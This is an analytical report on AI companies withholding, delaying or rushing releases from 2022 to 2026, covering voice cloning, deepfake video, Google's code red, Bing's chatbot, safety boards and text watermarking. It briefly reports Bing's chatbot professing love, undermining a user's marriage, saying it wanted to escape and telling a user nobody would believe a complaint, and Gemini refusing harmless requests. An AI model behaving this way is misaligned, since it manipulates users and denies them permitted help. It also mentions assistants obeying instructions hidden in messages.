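OpenAI held back one use of its voice model while selling others. It developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. In November it began offering developers six preset voices based on recordings by professional actors. The model could also copy anyone's voice from a 15-second sample, but OpenAI allowed only a few partners to use that feature. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which OpenAI published in March,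 says that imitating people's voices carries serious risks, especially in an election year, but does not measure those risks.

The restriction kept Voice Engine from people who could have benefited from it. One partner, a hospital research institute in Rhode Island, used it to restore the speech of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project.

OpenAI said that any wide release should check that speakers had knowingly added their voices, and should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The company could build both safeguards itself, but it also called for banks to stop using voices to verify customers and for the public to learn about deceptive AI content, which it could not bring about alone. OpenAI didn't say how much of this had to happen before a wide release, so nobody outside the company could tell when the conditions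 had been met. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) confirmed that the model was "not widely available yet", and custom voices were still restricted a year after the March announcement.

Microsoft's VASA-1, announced in April 2024, turned one photograph and a voice recording into a video of the person talking. It ran in real time on a single desktop graphics card, so an impostor could in principle have used it on a video call. Microsoft ruled out a demo or product until it was "certain that the technology will be used responsibly" (Biometric Update, *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*).

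Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *VASA-1* that they also trained a detector, which told the model's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. Like OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, it would make too many mistakes on a large platform. If it is equally accurate on real and fake videos, it would wrongly flag about 22,000 of every million real ones.

Withholding VASA-1 could probably delay misuse only for a while, because a capable group could afford to build something similar. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained it in about ten days on four workstation graphics cards, and a version trained on a tenth of the data still synchronised lips and speech better than earlier systems.

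### What the companies released later

| Model | Refusal | Later release | Delay | Was the problem fixed, or had rivals released first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | May 2022 | Imagen 2 in Google's Bard chatbot, February 2024 | About 20 months | Watermark added, bias not shown to be fixed; rivals first |
| Parti | June 2022 | Nothing under that name | Indefinite | Google continued with Imagen instead |
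| Imagen Video | October 2022 | A different model, Veo 2, for Gemini subscribers, April 2025 | About 30 months | Watermark added; rivals first |
| MusicLM | January 2023 | Public trial, May 2023 | Under 4 months | Artists' names blocked, copying not shown to be fixed; weaker rivals first |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Nothing under that name | Indefinite | Rivals released, Microsoft did not |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Demo of Audiobox, December 2023 | About 6 months | Watermark added; rivals first |
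| Voice Engine (custom voices) | March 2024 | Partners only | More than a year | Rivals released, OpenAI did not |
| VASA-1 | April 2024 | Copilot Portraits, September 2025 | About 17 months | Users can't supply a face; rivals first |

These delays may have given companies time to build filters, watermarks and safer products. VASA-1 is the best example of this. In September 2025 Microsoft used it to animate faces that people could talk to in its Copilot chatbot. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 pre-selected portraits, and Gülen (2025), in *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI*, adds that users had to be at least 18. Users could not upload a photograph of a politician or a former partner, so the product largely avoided the impersonation that Microsoft had warned about.

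HeyGen, one of OpenAI's partners, was already making custom human-like avatars for businesses before Microsoft announced VASA-1, so competition does not explain the timing well. Microsoft could probably have offered a fixed set of faces in 2024 too, so the delay may have had more to do with demand. In a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, said some users had told the company they would feel more comfortable talking to a face.

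Voicebox also fits the first reading, but less well. Meta named detection as the problem and added a watermark before it opened the Audiobox demo, but the watermark identifies only audio generated by Meta's own models. OpenAI also watermarked Voice Engine's audio, though it held back a similar tool for text.

The other interpretation is that companies stopped applying their stated reasons for withholding models once competitors had released theirs. This fits Imagen better, at least on bias. By the autumn of 2022, anyone could use DALL-E 2 or download Stable Diffusion. In 2023 Google began putting an invisible watermark in Imagen's pictures, which helps people recognise fakes but does not reduce stereotypes. Google later added Imagen 2 to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini, and in the same month had to stop the chatbot from generating images of people because the results were historically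 inaccurate. Google evidently still had no reliable way to decide how its image generator should portray people.

MusicLM fits the second reading only loosely. Two competing music generators, Riffusion and Mubert, were already online when Google refused to release MusicLM, and Agostinelli and colleagues had found it better than both, so the existence of these competitors can't explain why Google changed its mind by May. Pressure from ChatGPT on the whole company is a more likely cause, because no evidence that the model copied less was published in the intervening four months.

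Microsoft's VALL-E and OpenAI's Voice Engine are the main evidence against the second reading. The start-up ElevenLabs had offered voice copying to the public since January 2023, yet both companies kept their own models restricted. Impersonation has an identifiable victim and is easy to explain to a journalist or a court, so they had good reason to be more careful with voice copying than with stereotyped pictures. The restrictions also cost them relatively little, because OpenAI could sell preset voices made by the same model and Microsoft already had Custom Neural Voice.

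## How ChatGPT changed company reviews, 2022 to 2025

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, Google began to change how it approved AI products. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a chatbot into its search engine in February 2023, and Meta rewrote its review procedure in 2025. All three companies kept their safety reviews, but reviewers had less time and other people could more easily overrule them.

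### Google's code red

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2022. Google then planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a January 2023 New York Times article that was based partly on an internal slide presentation and republished by Khaleej Times. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had rarely been at the company since 2019, returned to review the strategy. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, said Pichai was soon working on features of individual products himself.

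In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives, held back new emotion-detection services. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the council met to review products that Google hoped to announce at its conference the following May.

The slides also described changes to the reviews. Through a fast track called the "Green Lane", Google pushed the staff who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. It would also look for ways to let development teams review their own work, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. For chatbot search, its priorities were correct facts, safety and keeping out misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without expecting to prevent it.

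Google was relaxing these standards even though its own analysis had found its tools worse than OpenAI's at recognising hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. These mostly expose Google to legal action, although a privacy failure also hurts the people whose details leak.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. It reports that Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team in December that products might not need 99% on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, though child safety still required 100%.

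Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores. If a score is the share of test cases a product passes, Gennai's suggestion would have allowed 15 to 20 times as many failures as before. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which the incumbent accepted more risk once a start-up had released first.

However, the old procedure was never as strict as the one Google described to Reuters in 2021. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, the cloud division's deals and products, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. So the lending committee, which deliberated for weeks and voted unanimously, worked in one of the few parts of Google where product teams could not skip the review.

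### Bard's launch over its reviewers' objections

Google asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard, shortly before releasing it to the public. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

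The next month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

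These accounts differ about who made the decision, but in both, the reviewers advised against a launch and more senior people went ahead. In Gennai's account, the reviewers' evaluation was one input to a decision by a group that included people responsible for revenue. That process fits the definition of a safety review only if someone involved could have refused the launch because of harm alone, and neither account establishes that anyone had that power.

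Google called Bard an "experiment", and employees said its leaders believed the public would forgive the product's shortcomings because of that label. The label would do little to protect users from dangerous advice, such as Bard's answers about diving. Bloomberg reported dangerous answers but no injuries. The evaluation is not public, so outsiders can't compare the harm predicted in it with the safeguards Google added. Some employees thought the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

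Others thought the earlier caution had been excessive. A former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers often tried out ideas on other companies' models first because Google's best models were so hard to access. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had described Google's refusal to release Meena, saw "some positive changes" in the new urgency. But staff responsible for safety and ethics said managers had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in those teams, although the responsible AI team had lost at least three members in layoffs in January.

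### Bing's chatbot and the five-turn limit

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, told him that it loved him and that he was not happily married, and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. Roose described feeling "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened" (Mollman, 2023).

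Microsoft had tested the chatbot before this. In a document for the British government's AI safety summit later that year, Microsoft described extensive red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One group worked with OpenAI to attack the model, another attacked the finished application, and a third used it as ordinary people would. Microsoft also released the chatbot in stages to fix problems before more people had access. In February, only a limited set of users had it (Fortune, 2023).

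In mid-February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one answer. It said that very long chats could confuse the model and that most people found what they wanted within five turns. The limit prevented rambling conversations and barely affected ordinary searches. Microsoft raised it to six turns within days and kept relaxing it over the following months.

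Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That explanation is less convincing because Microsoft had also tested the chatbot outside the lab, though a tester working briefly through a list of prompts could plausibly miss the behaviour. A spokesperson quoted by Semafor said the company had been testing a chat feature in India, based on earlier models, since late 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found documented complaints from a public test there in November 2022. One user wrote on a Microsoft support forum that the bot had turned rude and told them nobody would listen if they reported it.

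OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, had cautioned against putting its early model into Bing because it could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft therefore probably had this information in some form, though it may not have reached the people who decided on the launch.

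Microsoft took Tay offline within a day in 2016, but it kept Bing's chatbot online and limited the length of conversations. Tay had posted racist abuse on a public feed, which was worse than Bing's chatbot making an unwanted declaration of love to a user in a private chat. By 2023 Microsoft could also change a model's instructions and filters quickly. Tay was an experiment with no business behind it, while the new Bing was Microsoft's best chance in years to win searches from Google.

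### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed models jointly through the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's document for the summit dates the board's procedures to 2021. The two companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams then wrote up how they identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests, for the board to judge. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product built on the model, because filters and other safeguards can only be tested properly once they are in place.

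The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said the board's checks rarely seemed to slow anything down. He told The New York Times in June 2024 (republished by NZ Herald) that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and it did nothing to stop a wider launch.

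Kokotajlo had heard this from colleagues, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied it. Shaw said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. He later corrected himself and told the newspaper that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Shaw's admission is better evidence than Kokotajlo's account because it went against Microsoft's interest.

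Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell its board of directors about the test. An independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that it had approved only one.

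In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Windows Central describes a message in which Altman made the same claim about GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the claim.

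Murati's testimony supports the wider claim that executives tried to get around the safety board, but it concerns a different model from the one in India. She now runs a competing company, though she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Musk lost his suit, the first of his two court defeats by OpenAI within a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* (2026). The suit was about OpenAI's corporate structure, so its failure doesn't settle whether Murati was right.

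OpenAI's directors also had little say in the release that started the race. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her evidence calls for some caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

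When the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. In a later reply quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI pointed to an outside review, which concluded that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion is compatible with the accounts of the safety board, because directors can lose confidence in someone who misreports a procedure even if they don't think the product is dangerous.

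### From six months of tests to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before its release in March 2023. By the spring of 2024 its schedule was much tighter. Before the launch of GPT-4o that May, a company representative agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already checked version if the tests showed anything alarming. According to Sun Journal, the team rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities so that it could start as soon as it had the final model.

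This kind of fallback is a sensible way to protect a review from a fixed launch date, because a bad result would not force the company to cancel. It also shows that the date came first and the safety team had to plan around it.

By April 2025, some testers had only days to examine a new model, the Financial Times reported. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of them, who called this "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Software can repeat a known test faster than people can, but it helps less with faults that nobody has thought of. At least some of the people involved with Bing had not thought of two-hour conversations.

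### Gemini's images, AI Overviews and Recall

In 2024 Google and Microsoft each had to pull back products they had already launched or announced.

| Product | What failed | Had a review seen it? | What the company withdrew | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people (Google, February) | Historically false pictures and refusals of harmless requests | It knew of the bias problem, but apparently not of the faults in the fix | All new images of people | Six months, then a return for paying users first |
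| AI Overviews (Google, May) | Jokes and satire presented as advice | Google said its tests had not included such odd questions | Answers to some kinds of question | No full withdrawal; expansion to more countries in August |
| Recall (Microsoft, June) | Private screenshots stored with weak protection | Microsoft has not said | The whole feature, days before its release | About ten months until general availability |

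When users asked Gemini, formerly called Bard, for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or of America's founders, it produced images of people of several races, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped it from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, three weeks after adding the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests where a range was obviously wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

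Google's researchers cited stereotypes as a reason for withholding Imagen in 2022. The company had evidently tried to fix that problem, and the attempted fix caused the scandal. Testing a few dozen historical requests would probably have exposed the fault. Brin said in March that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly because it had not tested the feature thoroughly. Pichai promised staff better launch procedures and more red teaming.

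Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for half a year after its pictures offended many people, though they physically injured no one. Brand risk explains that decision better than safety does, but quality was also a problem, because the tool drew historical figures such as Vikings too inaccurately to be much use for teaching history.

Google released AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, to all users in the United States in May 2024. One summary, based on an old Reddit joke, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, said that people should eat at least one small rock a day.

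The summary about rocks shows a gap in how companies measure accuracy. It agreed with its source, so it could have passed a groundedness test like the one Google used for LaMDA. The search engine had found almost no serious page on how many rocks to eat, and summarised the one that existed.

Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that the company had tested the feature with red teams, typical questions and a share of real search traffic. Volunteers had also been trying an earlier version for a year. But almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and she said there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Google made more than a dozen changes, such as limiting the use of satire and forum posts and showing no summary for nonsensical questions.

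This is the clearest example of a fault that wide use exposed. But Google already knew that the web contains jokes, and a tester asked to act like a bored user might well have tried a silly question before release.

**Recall** was a Windows feature that took screenshots every few seconds so users could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to ship it on new laptops on 18 June. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, showed that Recall kept text from the screenshots in a database that malicious software could read. That text might include bank details, private messages or a patient's records.

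Microsoft first promised to leave Recall off unless users turned it on, and to add encryption and a sign-in check. Five days before the laptops went on sale, it removed the feature. It released a preview to testers in November and made the feature generally available in April 2025. The company had not given Recall to its usual volunteer testers before announcing it, and it hasn't published its reviewers' conclusions. Weeks before the announcement, chief executive Satya Nadella had told employees to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority.

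Beaumont found the flaw using only an early copy. Microsoft could have found it through a limited preview in the spring, without making a public announcement that it then had to reverse.

Google never fully withdrew AI Overviews, even though its bad advice could in principle have made someone ill. It was also the product most directly exposed to competition from chatbots. That fits the idea that companies pull back further when they have less to lose by doing so. But three cases are very few, and there are other explanations. For example, Microsoft had to rebuild part of Recall, while Google could block whole types of question within days.

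### Meta's automated reviews and chatbot rules

In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached most users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team would then check for itself that it had met those requirements.

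Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine new or complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. However, NPR reported that the documents showed the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would mean higher risks.

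Microsoft also uses software to sort its launches, but it sends sensitive cases to a human panel. Such a system depends on the answers people enter. Teams can't report a danger they haven't noticed, and a deadline gives them some reason to describe a feature as routine. But a company that changes its products thousands of times a year can't debate each change for weeks, and filtering out trivial cases gives assessors more time for serious ones.

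That August, Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. The rules permitted a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. They also allowed false medical information, because no policy required chatbots to be accurate. Google's safety rules for LaMDA had prohibited all medical advice.

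Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It has not explained why so many reviewers approved them. A plausible reason is that people rarely read 200 pages of examples closely, but managers were also under pressure from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Two people told Reuters that he had scolded managers for introducing chatbot companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

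More time might not have helped. The reviewers had the problem in writing and still gave their approval, so neither a fast-track review nor a lack of public feedback explains the result.

### Did competition weaken reviews, or did public use improve them?

Companies defended early releases as a way to learn. In February 2023 the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said that no company could perfect a product in the laboratory and that people had to try it out. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) quotes him and argues that companies should instead keep products in the laboratory until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

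Neither position works very well as a general rule. A company that followed the stricter policy might never release a chatbot, because tests can't cover every question. Mehdi's argument holds only if the company didn't already know what was wrong. If employees or early testers had found a fault before launch, the company didn't need the public to discover it.

Bard fails that test badly, because thousands of employees had seen the warning about its wrong answers. Bing's chatbot probably fails it too, given the complaints from India. Google's explanation of AI Overviews is more believable, at least for the strangest questions. Gemini's images fall in between. Nobody has shown that reviewers saw the false pictures, but Brin himself blamed the testing. With Recall, Microsoft needed outside experts more than it needed the public.

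Companies learned from public use how often faults occurred and which ones people minded. Employees could tell Google that Bard made things up, but not whether millions of people would use it anyway. Microsoft learned that simply limiting the length of conversations prevented most of the disturbing ones. These lessons were useful, but users took the risk, often without knowing they were helping with a test.

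The evidence that competition weakened reviews is strongest at Google, where the timing is close and the slides and Gennai's remarks describe a lower standard. It's weaker at Meta, which had several reasons to want faster launches, and Recall had no obvious competitor. All of this evidence comes from failures and unhappy staff. A review that stopped a bad product after 2022 would not have made the news, so the record probably makes the reviews look worse than they were.

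A company can also learn from how people use a model before giving everyone the full version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In March 2025 OpenAI described its approach as "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an earlier view that very powerful AI would arrive suddenly.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release had followed iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the company's new account favoured releasing a model unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger. Bard's reviewers could not have met that standard in March 2023, because they could show that its advice on landing a plane was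 wrong, but not that anyone would follow it.

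## Releases held back for revenue, secrecy, quality or cost, 2023 to 2026

Companies also hold back AI work that nobody considers dangerous. OpenAI did not release a tool for recognising text written by ChatGPT, and its own survey suggested the tool could drive users away. Google DeepMind began delaying papers that might help competitors. Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google each announced a model or an assistant and then took much longer than planned to release it, mostly because it did not work well enough.

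### OpenAI's text watermark

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but that a program with the right key can find. OpenAI built one for ChatGPT by changing how the model selects tokens, the words and parts of words that it writes one at a time, according to *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector*. The company has not published its exact method, but a simple scheme of this kind works as follows:

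1. Before writing each word, the program combines a secret key with the preceding words and uses the result to split its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The split looks random and changes from word to word.
2. The program makes the green words slightly more likely. If "big" and "large" fit equally well and only "big" is green, it will tend to write "big".
3. It can still use a red word when no green one makes sense.
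4. To check a document, a detector with the same key works out the split at each position and counts the green words.

About half the words in a text written by a person should be green. If 140 out of 200 are green, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 100 million. A 20-word passage with 14 green words has the same proportion, but chance alone would produce at least that many about once in 17 passages. The detector therefore needs a fairly long text, and its result is a probability.

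In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing had been ready for about a year. According to Search Engine Journal, internal documents described the tool as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. OpenAI had said in 2019 that a working detector would need that level of accuracy. Staff had argued for roughly two years about whether to release it. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

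In an April 2023 survey commissioned by OpenAI, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, according to the *Journal* article that Willison (2024) quotes. Many summaries leave out the condition about a rival, but it matters because it means OpenAI could lose users by acting alone even if the tool worked perfectly. This is a business conflict as defined earlier, and a rule that applied to every chatbot would remove most of it.

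Survey answers are a poor guide to how many people would really leave. Still, The Decoder (2024) described business concerns as the likely reason for OpenAI's reluctance. The *Journal*, in a passage that Columbia Journalism Review also quotes, described employees as torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

OpenAI gave two other reasons in an update to a blog post on 4 August 2024. One was that people could easily remove the mark, which survived light paraphrasing but not translation or a complete rewrite by another AI model. This fits the scheme above, because changing a few sentences leaves most of the green words in place, while replacing nearly every word destroys the pattern.

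The company also worried that the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language, a concern that Cloud Wars called legitimate. A watermark is much less likely than a detector based on writing style to mistake such a person's own words for a machine's. But it would expose someone who had only asked ChatGPT to correct their grammar, and a teacher might treat them like a student who had ChatGPT write the whole essay.

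Both of OpenAI's reasons have some merit, but neither is a strong case for releasing nothing. A removable watermark would still catch students who didn't remove it, and OpenAI could have tried the tool with a few universities first. Google did watermark text from its Gemini chatbot, and reported in October 2024 that users had rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a test of nearly 20 million responses. But that test measured answer quality, so it is little evidence of how users would react if teachers could check their essays.

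In 2023, OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". The detailed wording covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI did not break the promise by withholding its text watermarking tool. It did add information about origin to images from its DALL-E 3 generator. OpenAI wrote in its post that it was still considering the text watermark, although some news outlets ran headlines saying it had scrapped the tool.

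Unlike the withheld models in earlier sections, the watermark was a safeguard. OpenAI hesitated to release it partly out of concern for users, but this left people who unknowingly received AI-written text less protected.

### DeepMind's rules on publishing research

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Eight years earlier, Google had published the Transformer design that OpenAI built on.

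By 2025, DeepMind was waiting six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in an extract on Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look weak or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One scientist said DeepMind had blocked a paper on a ChatGPT vulnerability because publishing it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it gives the affected firm time to fix the problem before publication.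 This is normal practice in computer security and can delay a paper without any commercial motive.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its teams could still publish under its updated policies. That reply and most of what the scientists said could both be true, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers a year and still hold back the most valuable ones.

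The six-month limit suggests a commercial motive, because a method that criminals could use will probably still be dangerous after six months, while a commercial advantage can shrink a great deal in that time. Withholding papers that embarrass Gemini protects the brand but does not keep technical help from competitors.

Google had published its research on Imagen and Parti but kept the models private. Under the new rules, it could release a product and withhold the research. Outsiders could then test the product, but they might not learn about faults that the company's researchers had already found.

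Secrecy may have led some staff to leave Google. Fortune (2026) reported that 25% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki, a company that tracks where AI researchers work. Zeki's researchers suggested that DeepMind's publication rules had weakened one of its main attractions for scientists. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but these competitors also offered a lot of money, and Anthropic and OpenAI staff could hope to become rich when their companies went public.

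### Four late products

Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google had all told the public about the following products before they were ready.

| Product | Announced | Company's account of the delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's more personal Siri | June 2024 | It was not reliable enough | In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini |
| Amazon's new Alexa | September 2023 | It still made things up and answered too slowly | Early access from March 2025, open to everyone in the United States in February 2026 |
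| Meta's Behemoth | April 2025 | It was still in training when Meta announced it | Meta did not release it that year |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | It was still in testing | Unreleased in August 2026; Gemini 4 Carbon became available in November |

**Siri.** Apple had promised a version of Siri that could search a user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. For example, a user could ask when their mother's flight would land, and Siri would find the flight in an old email and check its progress. In March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than expected. Bloomberg then reported that a senior manager had told the Siri team they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

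Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave much the same explanation in interviews that June. He said Apple had a working version, but it became unreliable when people strayed from the expected requests. The leaked figures agree with the public explanation, which makes quality a convincing reason. Security may also have contributed, though Apple did not give that as its reason. An assistant that reads private messages and acts on them could obey an instruction that a stranger had hidden in one.

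**Alexa.** Amazon demonstrated a version of its voice assistant built on a large language model in September 2023. Sixteen months later Rohit Prasad, who led the company's work on advanced AI, told the *Financial Times* that invented answers had to be "close to zero" and that speed and reliability still needed work. The old Alexa was limited, but it reliably set timers and switched on lights in millions of homes, and Amazon could not replace it with an assistant that conversed better but sometimes failed at those tasks.

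Cost was also a problem, since a language model needs more computing power for each request, and Amazon had sold many of its speakers cheaply and made Alexa free to use. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 at $19.99 a month, but included it in Prime, its paid membership. The price suggests that Amazon needed both a better model and a way to pay for the new assistant, though it doesn't show which took longer.

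Meta announced **Behemoth** alongside two smaller models in its Llama 4 family. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta said it already beat leading competitors on several science and mathematics tests. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers were struggling to improve it, and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance on earlier models to justify a release. The planned release had moved from April to June, then to the autumn or later.

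Meta had at least used Behemoth's outputs to help train the two smaller models. A company can therefore recover part of the cost of a model it never sells. Running a model of this size for the public would have added to the expense, and few outsiders could have afforded the hardware to run it themselves.

**Gemini 3.5 Pro.** Google wrote on 19 May 2026 that it was already using the model internally and looked forward "to rolling it out next month" (PYMNTS, *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*, 2026). It missed the June date. On 16 July Bloomberg reported, citing ten current and former employees, that Google was still trying to improve the model's coding. Google had updated the training data in late June, but the results were disappointing, according to Dunya News' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026).

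A Google spokesperson was less specific, saying that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, releasing other models quickly and working with the US government on model testing. The government had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 over security concerns, so official tests could also have added to Google's delay. But the missed coding goals that employees described are enough to explain most of it.

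Google's size was part of the trouble, because it had to fit each model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube, and many people had a say before a release. *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, 杨's fuller account of Bloomberg's report, describes separate coding tools under development in the cloud division, DeepMind and the Android team. Google had also at first restricted its employees from using Gemini to write or analyse code, because it feared that company secrets would end up in the training data. It later relaxed the rule, but by then it had lost many chances to learn from its own programmers, which may have made the model worse.

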